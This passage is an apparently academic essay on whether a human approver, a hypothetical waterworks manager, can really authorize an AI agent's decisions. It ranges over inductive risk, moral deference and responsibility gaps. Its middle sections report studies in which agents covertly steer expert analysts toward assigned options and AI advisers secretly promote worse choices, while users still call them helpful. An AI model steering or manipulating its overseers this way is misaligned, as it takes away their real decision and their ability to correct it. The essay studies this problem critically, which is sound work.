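"The pipes passed the corrosion test" is a claim of this kind. Suppose the laboratory passes pipes when the chance of a lead problem is below 5 percent. That limit is right, by the earlier rule for how reliable an agent has to be, for someone who thinks a lead problem is 19 times as bad as a successful switch is good. The limit should be about 1 percent for someone who thinks it is 100 times as bad. The laboratory could therefore pass pipes that the manager would reject based on her own values, without either of them noticing. Every decisive claim reported only as a pass or fail has this problem.

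Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, without accepting any hypothesis themselves. They couldn't sensibly accept a hypothesis on everyone's behalf, because people use the same hypothesis for different purposes. For example, how sure one needs to be that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus depends on who will receive it. On this view, the laboratory should report "a 3 percent chance of a lead problem" and let the manager compare it with her own limit.

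Rudner had anticipated this argument and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 3 percent has accepted a hypothesis about the probability. Jeffrey thought someone could have a degree of confidence without accepting any further claim about it.

Heather Douglas replies in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that values enter long before anyone calculates a final probability. She discusses studies of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about how many showed tumors. A pathologist who is unsure about a slide still has to record something. Counting doubtful slides as malignant makes dioxin look more dangerous, which risks needless regulation, while counting them as benign risks people's health. These decisions shape the data later used to calculate the probability. Douglas thinks values can help settle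 how much evidence is enough, but that wanting a claim to be true is no reason to believe it.

The waterworks agent faces similar decisions. If the town's records don't say what a pipe is made of, the agent has to treat it as lead or as something else. But it can repeat the analysis with the opposite choices more easily than a pathologist can. Suppose the chance of a lead problem ranges from 2 to 10 percent, depending on those choices. The flipping point then ranges from 1.25 down to 0.25. A manager whose w is 0.1 or 2 gets the same answer either way and can ignore the dispute about pipe records, but one whose w is 0.5 needs to know about it because it could change the answer. Jeffrey's division therefore works as an approximation, and the agent can often tell the manager when the approximation is good enough, provided the agent varies the choices that matter.

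Experiments suggest that agents let prior beliefs influence factual work by default. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that giving agents a prior belief, without asking for any particular result, led them to choose analyses that fitted it. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), an agent studied how an exposure affected the incidence of disease. Its conclusions differed by 88 percentage points between a framing that matched prior beliefs and one that went against them. The gap fell to 72 points when the prompt specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when it also identified measurements taken after the exposure. A person who can define the question this precisely therefore gets a less slanted answer, but doing so takes expertise the manager lacks.

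*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) gives some support to Jeffrey's view. When a prompt pushed one agent to support a hypothesis, its numerical estimates barely changed. But its written conclusions nearly always supported the hypothesis, so the manager would have done better to read the estimates.

### What to measure

Even an accurate number reflects a choice about what to count. Suppose that after the switch, 990 of 1,000 homes have 2 parts per billion of lead in their water and ten have 100. The average is about 3. The town would meet the federal standard that applied in Washington, because far fewer than a tenth of samples would exceed 15 parts per billion, but ten households would be drinking water with nearly seven times that much lead.

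The laboratory could confirm any of these statements, so checking them won't show whether the agent picked the right one. Using the average assumes that small improvements in many homes can make up for severe exposure in a few, which many people would reject. Turner (2026) points out in *AI advice and expert judgment* that the choice of what to measure can change a recommendation even when the code and calculations are correct. The manager could make this choice herself before the analysis starts, since she only has to know whom she is worried about to ask about the worst-affected homes.

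### Deferring on moral questions

An AI might one day give better moral advice than the manager, so the second assumption needs a defence too. Many philosophers think it is a mistake to defer to others on purely moral questions, even to reliable advisers. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Hills imagines Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat and realizes that it raises a moral question. Instead of thinking about it, she asks a friend and believes the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor may have learned something true, but she doesn't understand why. Hills thinks people should aim for that understanding, because they need it to act for the reasons that make an action right.

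Sarah McGrath argues in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) that it is hard to identify a moral expert to defer to. Anyone can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but people have no similarly independent way to check who is right about morality.

On the other side, David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) describes someone who tends to support his country's wars at first and regret it later, while a friend judges them correctly from the start. If he relies on his own judgment about the next war, he needlessly risks other people's lives. Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) adds that people often ask friends for moral advice, which is sensible when their own interests may be biasing their judgment.

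Enoch's argument seems stronger for a public official. If better advice would spare the residents harm, the manager's interest in her own moral understanding is a poor reason to ignore it. But she would need grounds for thinking that the agent's advice is better, and McGrath's problem makes those grounds hard to find. The man in Enoch's example trusts his friend because he later came to agree with him. The manager could test the agent similarly, by comparing its advice with what she thinks a year later, but the test would work only if the agent hadn't shaped her later opinion.

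### Choices without a right answer

Ruth Chang's work suggests that in some cases there is no right answer for a better adviser to find. Someone choosing between careers in law and philosophy may find neither better. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice, but often it doesn't. Chang concludes that the options can be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. She argues that a person facing such a choice can commit to one option and so give herself a reason that makes it right for her.

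The manager could try the same test. If she is torn over the switch, she can ask whether it would help to learn that lead might rise in 39 homes instead of 40. If she would be just as torn, the options may be on a par, in which case further analysis by the agent will not find a better one. The agent might predict which option she would choose, but that is different from committing to it.

Some philosophers, such as John Broome, think these cases show only that "better" is vague. Chang's main examples are also of people shaping their own lives, whereas the manager would be committing a whole town. That might be a reason to leave a truly hard choice to the elected council.

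A right answer wouldn't settle who should give it either. David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that political experts don't gain the right to rule by being correct. Likewise, an AI with better moral judgment than the manager's may be worth asking, but it has no more right to set the town's acceptable level of lead than the retired engineer had to approve the switch. This defence of the human role doesn't depend on people being better at ethics, but it also limits the manager's discretion. Her authority comes from the town, so the w she uses should reflect what residents could accept and not just her own tastes.

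### Experts and an agent with a hidden leaning

Leaving the trade-off to the manager achieves little if she adopts the agent's view of it. *Who's Aligned to Whom* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports the trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, which tested whether experts adopt an agent's view when a question has more than one defensible answer.

Fifty analysts with training in causal inference evaluated an advisory service that a fictional farming cooperative offered its members. They worked with Claude Code and then recommended whether to roll the service out to all farms or discontinue it. The cooperative's board wanted productivity to rise by about 3 to 4 percent but hadn't defined productivity. Each analyst had to make four choices, each of which could move the estimate by several percentage points.

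For each of these choices, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two options the agent would favor. The agent was instructed to make the best honest case for that option, falsify nothing, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips. The breakdown below comes from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

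| Choice | The two options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
| How to weight farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes after enrolling, or levels with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms, or all members | 81% |

Overall, the analysts followed the agent 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. So the opposite coin flip would have reversed roughly 72 percent of their choices. The other 28 percent would have been the same either way, and half of those happened to match the agent's leaning.

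Forming an opinion first gave analysts only limited protection against the agent's influence. In 38 cases, an analyst took a side before the agent did. They switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed and 6 percent when it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background and writing a detailed plan, then accepted the agent's objections in a single line. Experience, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

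The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favored a rollout, 54 percent of analysts recommended one, compared with 36 percent when it favored discontinuing the service. The estimated effect of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But by then the earlier choices had largely determined the analysts' estimates. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time.

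Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were about as confident as those who had resisted it at least once (71 and 73 out of 100).

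Analysts who repeated the agent's argument may have found it good and made it their own, or they may have just gone along with it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open which happened. The problem is that the agent could argue honestly for either side, and most analysts would have defended the other option if the coin had landed differently.

The agent seems to have improved the work in other ways. Three of the 50 analyses done with it had serious flaws, compared with six of the 11 done without it, and the median time was 65 minutes instead of 90. But the 11 analysts who worked without the agent had chosen to, so they may have differed from the rest. The results were less favorable in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), which studied 20 professionals who all used the same agent. Those who handed over the most work got further with the task, but their solutions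 were invalid more often.

The trial was limited to one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis, and the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They also told the agent to take sides, which a commercial product may do less consistently. But KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that an agent without these instructions chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs, so ordinary agents also favor some options over others. If 300 towns asked the same model about chloramine, they might all give lead the same weight and take their agreement as confirmation.

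### What this means for the part reserved for people

The trial counts against the proposed division of labor because it concerned the kind of question that the proposal leaves to humans. The laboratory can catch an agent that gets a checkable claim wrong, but a reviewer looking for errors will find none when both answers are defensible. The manager could say yes, give good reasons and feel that the decision was hers when the agent had in effect already made it, which is ratification by the definition used here.

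People may hold on to their values more firmly than to their statistical methods. A farm analyst has little reason to care how the cooperative weights its farms, but the manager may care a great deal about infants and lead. Still, AI advice seems able to sway people even on more personal choices. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 people, some of whom got advice from an AI that was secretly promoting a worse option. Preferences shifted toward that option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a friend. Most people still called the advisers helpful.

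People also hand over value judgments to AI without being pressured to. Anthropic analyzed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 and found a severe potential for distorted value judgments in about 1 in 2,100. Typically, users had asked what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and accepted the answer with little resistance. An automated classifier produced this rate, which measures potential rather than confirmed harm.

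### Asking first and arguing both sides

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask for the person's view before giving its own, or present the best case for each option. In the trial, the agent gave its view first in 77 percent of the decisions. In 39 percent, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The manager could write down her w, or at least which side of 0.5 it falls on, before she opens the agent's analysis. She may still change her mind, since analysts who had already taken a side usually switched when the agent disagreed. Forming a view first didn't help Neely's physicians either. But a written answer would show her that she had changed her mind, and she could then ask whether she had learned a new fact or just heard a persuasive argument. If the agent has told her that lead can harm infants at levels she had thought safe, she has a good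 reason to raise her w.

In the trial, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Presenting the case for each option would partly correct this, but an agent that writes both cases can still make one weaker, perhaps without anyone intending it. A second agent rewarded for defending the other option would have less reason to weaken the case for it.

The agent could also leave out its recommendation. It would report that the choice changes at 0.5, describe what a year of raised lead means for a household, and ask which side of 0.5 she is on. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people working alone. These remedies all take time. Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarizes two studies in which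 showing people the choices an agent had made without being asked reduced deference but added review time or mental effort. The manager could spend an extra hour on the disinfectant decision, though not on every pump schedule.

### The right decision for the wrong reasons

Even if the manager settles the trade-off herself and the agent recommends what she would have chosen, it may have done so for reasons she rejects. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated recommendations from the reasons behind them in a study of 121 people. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas.

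One dilemma was whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, the first adviser recommended the party because attending shows care. The second also recommended the party, but because it would help the person's reputation. The third recommended staying home because caring for a friend over the years means not overextending oneself.

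When asked which adviser they would consult, people chose the third, which shared their reasons but not their decision, 40 percent of the time, the first 31 percent and the second 29 percent. The study didn't measure whether the advice changed anyone's mind, but perhaps people wanted to hear an alternative in terms they cared about. If so, an agent presenting the case against the manager's preference should base it on her values. If she wants to refuse because of the infants, it could point out that by-products may harm children too.

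The preference for the third adviser faded when people considered using the advisers for new tasks. They declined all three in 12 percent of cases when the AI would only be consulted, 27 percent when it would draft a message and 38 percent when it would act for them. These choices were hypothetical, and the drafting tasks differed from the others. But even when an adviser had matched both their decisions and their reasons, people were not reliably more willing to let it act.

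Matching decisions alone are a weak basis for giving an agent standing permission. The manager might refuse the switch because of the infants, while the agent recommends refusing because residents could sue. Her approval record would not show that their reasons differ. If the town then bought insurance against lawsuits, the manager would still want to avoid the lead, but the agent would no longer have a reason to.

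## Responsibility for approving what one does not understand

Suppose the manager approves the switch to chloramine without understanding it, and a year later doctors find lead in the blood of children in the oldest part of town. The laboratory test had failed, but the agent had reported a pass. The residents want to know who is responsible. The agent has no money to compensate them. The manager's approval is on record with the date and time, but she says she could not have known.

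### Control and knowledge

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually set two conditions for holding someone responsible for an outcome. The *control condition* is that the person could influence the outcome and acted freely, unlike a man whom the wind blows through a shop window. The *knowledge condition* is that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what might follow. A host who serves poisoned tea with no reason to suspect it does not meet this condition.

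An approver who understood nothing may still meet the control condition for responsibility. If the switch needed the manager's approval and she was free to refuse, she could have prevented it without knowing any chemistry. She had much less control if the agent had already let the chlorine run low.

The knowledge condition is harder to apply. The manager didn't know that the pipes had failed the test. But she knew that the town had lead pipes, that ammonia would go into everyone's water and that she had not understood the 400 pages. Unlike the host, she knew she was taking a risk, even if she couldn't say how large it was. An approver who mistook the request for a notification would not have known they were taking a risk.

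People seem to judge their own responsibility by similar conditions. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. But a manager may also feel innocent because she stopped paying attention months ago, even though inattention is a poor excuse.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

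A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it crashes. People blame him anyway, because he was in control when he started drinking and knew he would have to drive home. Philosophers call this reasoning *tracing*.

Tracing also applies to ignorance. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He doesn't know the danger, but he would have known if he had read a recent medical journal. If he is to blame for the injury, it is because he failed to read the journal earlier. The manager's earlier choices might include taking a job she was not qualified for, closing the details on every request, or not calling the laboratory.

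Tracing is less convincing when the person could not have foreseen where the earlier choice would lead. Manuel Vargas raises this problem in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) with the example of Jeff, who sets out as a teenager to become a jerk because jerks seem popular. Decades later, he lays off employees without noticing how cruelly he does it. As a teenager, he could hardly have foreseen those layoffs.

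Overseers who lose their skills raise a similar problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents erode the skills people need to oversee them. Suppose the manager could once read a corrosion study but lost the ability over five years in which the town told her to leave such work to the agent. No single decision made her incompetent, and she may not have noticed the change. Tracing then places most of the responsibility on the town, which chose the arrangement and could have kept her in practice.

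Gideon Rosen, in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), and Michael Zimmerman, in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), argue that tracing rarely ends in blame. If the manager did wrong out of ignorance, she is to blame only if she is to blame for being ignorant. That requires an earlier wrong, such as not calling the laboratory. But if she sincerely thought there was no need to call, she did that out of ignorance too, and the same question arises again. The chain can end in blame only at a choice she knew she shouldn't make. Rosen adds that outsiders can seldom tell whether someone acted against her better judgment or had talked herself into thinking it was fine. He concludes that people should almost never be confident in blaming anyone.

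William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that a person can be to blame for her ignorance if she could reasonably have been expected to avoid it but failed to because of faults such as laziness or arrogance. She doesn't need to have known at the time that she was doing wrong. This seems closer to how people judge officials. Most residents would blame a manager for never wondering whether she ought to check what goes into the water.

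The skeptical argument also applies less strongly to approvers than to most people, because an approver who receives a request knows that somebody wants her to check something. If she thinks "I really should look at this" and clicks yes anyway, she has made the kind of choice that Rosen and Zimmerman accept as the end of the chain. Their argument applies more strongly to an approver who trusts an agent after years of good results and sincerely believes that this is enough.

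### Willful ignorance

Criminal law has long dealt with people who deliberately avoid learning the facts. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a hidden compartment. He said he hadn't known the drugs were there. The Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction, holding that deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge.

The US Supreme Court set out two requirements for willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its design infringed any patents, without telling him it was a copy. The Court found enough evidence of willful blindness.

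To meet this standard, the manager would have to suspect that the pipes had probably failed the test and avoid the laboratory for that reason. Failing to read 400 pages would not be enough. She would come close to meeting the standard if she asked an engineer to confirm that the switch was safe but withheld the data that worried her. Otherwise, a court would more likely ask whether she was reckless, meaning that she consciously ignored a serious and unjustified risk, or negligent, meaning that she missed a risk a reasonable person would have noticed.

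The doctrine puts the manager in the same legal position as someone who knew about the lead, but it doesn't give her any understanding of the choice she was supposed to make for the town.

### The responsibility gap

Perhaps the manager did everything anyone could reasonably ask, and the agent still made a mistake nobody could have predicted. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines will make such cases common. The maker of an ordinary machine is responsible for how it behaves because he decided how it would work. A learning machine changes its behavior through experience, so neither its maker nor its user can fully predict or control it. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for the harm they do.

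One reply is that there is no gap, because someone chose to take the risk. A person who releases a tiger in a park can't predict whom it will bite, but is still to blame for the bite. If the manager knew that the agent could fail in unpredictable ways and let it change the water anyway, she is responsible for taking that risk. But this reply works only when the risk was unreasonable. If the agent was safer than any available engineer, she did nothing wrong by relying on it, and Matthias's gap remains.

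Another reply is that people share the responsibility. The developer trained the agent, the town bought it and set the manager's workload, and the manager approved its action. Responsibility need not shrink as more people share it, though the usual worry is that each will blame the others. If two people rob a bank together, each is fully to blame for the robbery. Still, several people can each make a small, forgivable mistake and together cause a harm for which nobody deserves much blame.

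Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose a third answer in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*. They suggest that someone of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if this agreement is the person's only connection to the harm. A mayor could do the same for the waterworks agent. The mayor would then have a strong reason to ask how reliable the agent is before signing, and could refuse. But this acceptance makes more sense as a promise to pay for any harm and explain it, because accepting responsibility for a mistake doesn't make it one's own fault.

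### Blame, liability and the duty to answer

These replies partly concern different things. *Blame* is the judgment that someone acted badly, and it requires that the person had both control and knowledge. *Liability* is an obligation to pay or accept a penalty, and the law can impose it on people who did nothing wrong. Employers, for example, often have to pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work. The *duty to answer* is an obligation to explain a decision to the people it affected. The legal philosopher Antony Duff stresses in *Answering for Crime* (2007) that someone who has to answer for an outcome may have a good answer.

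Matthias's gap mainly concerns blame. A town can settle who pays by contract or insurance, and it can appoint someone to answer to residents. If the manager checked the decisive claims and the laboratory made an error that nobody could have caught, she might deserve no blame. The laboratory's insurer might pay, and she would still have to explain her decision at a public meeting.

The duty to answer can therefore require more understanding than blame does. An approver who understood nothing can deserve blame for that, but she can't give residents much of an answer. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that work on human oversight usually centers on the professional who uses the AI. In Ji's view, the central question is whether the people subject to a decision can understand, question and reshape it. An approver who can only say that the agent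 recommended the decision would not help the town's residents do any of these.

### Moral crumple zones

Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, whereas the blamed person protects the system and often the company behind it.

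One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off and the pilots mishandled the plane. Much of the blame went to the pilots, but automation had done most of the flying until then and had left pilots with little practice at flying such a plane by hand at high altitude.

Someone who did make a mistake can also become a crumple zone. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. The safety driver was looking away from the road, and police found that her phone had been streaming a television show. But Uber's software had failed to recognize the pedestrian, and the company had recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received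 three years' probation. She deserved some of the blame, but probably not all of it.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies and finds that they rely on people to catch algorithms' errors, which the evidence suggests people mostly can't do. The policies may therefore do harm by legitimizing flawed systems. A government that wouldn't let a faulty algorithm decide who gets welfare may allow it once an official has to sign each decision, and the official then gets the blame for the algorithm's errors. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show that the proposed oversight works, before asking the public to accept it.

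In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor warns that organizations should not use human oversight to deflect accountability, and that operators may be afraid to override a recommendation in case it later proves right. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the supervisor suggests that the organization should treat the system as if it were making the decisions on its own.

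Human oversight may still be worth having, since an approver who catches one bad switch in five might spare some towns a great deal of harm. But Green argues that a system should not get credit for a safeguard that nobody has shown to work.

### 1.2 seconds per denial

In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, signed off on denials in bulk. A computer system called PxDx checked each patient's diagnosis against a list of the illnesses for which Cigna considered the test or procedure acceptable. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the system flagged the claim, and a company doctor denied it without opening the patient's file.

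Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, whereas five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

The doctors could not have told justified denials from unjustified ones, because they didn't see the records they needed to do so. One patient's $350 blood test confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay until an outside doctor reviewed his file seven months after the test and found the test medically necessary. According to an internal document, Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal such denials.

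Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said that no patient was denied care, since the reviews took place after treatment.

The doctors may also have had limited freedom to slow down. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a Cigna doctor who reviewed cases that nurses had prepared. She found files with the wrong name, body part or disease. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. Day says her bosses told her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job.

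Patients sued Cigna, which asked the court to dismiss the case. Cigna argued that its doctors used the PxDx algorithm to make decisions, so it had kept its promise that a medical director would determine whether treatment was necessary. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the insurance plan's plain language. California law also requires a licensed health professional to make such denials, and the court found that, on the patients' account, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim could not even oversee the algorithm.

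The ruling does not establish that Cigna did any of this, because at that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. He dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits but let them try again. He also found no evidence that PxDx had processed the insurance claims of three of the six patients. In its answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking the law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August shows that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that the trial was set for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

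So far the doctors have not become a moral crumple zone, because the patients sued the company. If the allegations are true, the doctors knew they were signing denials without looking at patients' records, so they could deserve some blame, depending on how much pressure they were under. But even then, their signatures didn't authorize the denials, because the plan had promised a doctor's decision and signing the computer's output didn't make it one.

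### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define when someone can oversee an AI system effectively. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and set four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can really change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option".
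- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including the risks and what she can do about them. She doesn't need perfect knowledge.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for everyone's interests.

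Sterz and colleagues also use the first three conditions as their conditions for moral responsibility, and they conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. So if an employer gives its overseers too little time or information to know about a danger, they are not an effective safeguard against it, and the employer can't fairly blame them for missing it. The employer may itself be responsible, since Sterz and colleagues allow several parties to be responsible for the same risk.

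An approver who knows nothing because she never bothered to ask can still be responsible, although the definition seems to excuse her. Tracing bases her responsibility on the earlier choice not to ask. If the manager had the time, the ability and a good reason to call the laboratory on Tuesday, she met all three conditions when she chose not to call, and she can be responsible for what she didn't know on Wednesday.

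Holding overseers accountable can make them more careful, but it can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues point out that someone who has to write a report every time she overrides the system may let a bad output stand. If the waterworks requires a written reason for each rejection, it should also require one for each approval.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, monitor its operation, interpret and override its output, and stop the system (European Commission, *Article 14*). The article does not require the overseer to understand the reasons for each decision.

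This is close to calibrated trust, because the manager would have to know what the agent is good at but would not have to follow the corrosion chemistry. The requirement is realistic, and meeting it gives her some of the epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues describe. But if she knows that an agent is unreliable on corrosion, she knows only that she should ask someone else, not whether the agent is wrong this time. Langer and colleagues add that it is hard to say when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough.

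The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. The list also includes safety components in the water supply, so a European town with a waterworks agent like the manager's might have to comply from December 2, 2027.

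Employers have until then to decide who their overseers will be. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that the rules don't identify this person, and expects many companies to give the job to an existing employee. If she has to do it on top of her other work, with no extra time and no power to delay anything, she could easily become a moral crumple zone.

### Enough for blame, too little for authorization

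A person can be to blame for approving an action even if her approval was not enough to authorize it. The manager deserves blame if she knowingly took an unjustified risk with the town's water, and knowing that she had checked nothing can be enough to make the risk a knowing one. The less carefully she looked, the more blame she deserves. But to authorize the switch, she had to decide that it was worth making, which she could not do without grasping what was at stake, so looking less carefully also made her approval less of a decision.

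The manager can be to blame for the agent's switch even if she never authorized it. A night guard who waves a truck through the gate without looking has not decided that it should come in, but he is still to blame if the driver robs the warehouse. So is anyone who told him to wave every truck through. Likewise, blaming the manager for her careless approval doesn't clear a town that gave her 200 requests a day, or a developer that knew nobody was reading them.

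A person can also authorize an action without being to blame for the harm it causes. A manager who understood the choice and had the decisive claims checked has authorized the switch, but she deserves no blame if lead later gets into the water because of a laboratory error that nobody could have caught.

If a town wants a human approver mainly to have someone to blame, a manager who approves everything is enough. Finding her at fault afterwards would not show that she, or anyone else, had decided to change the water.
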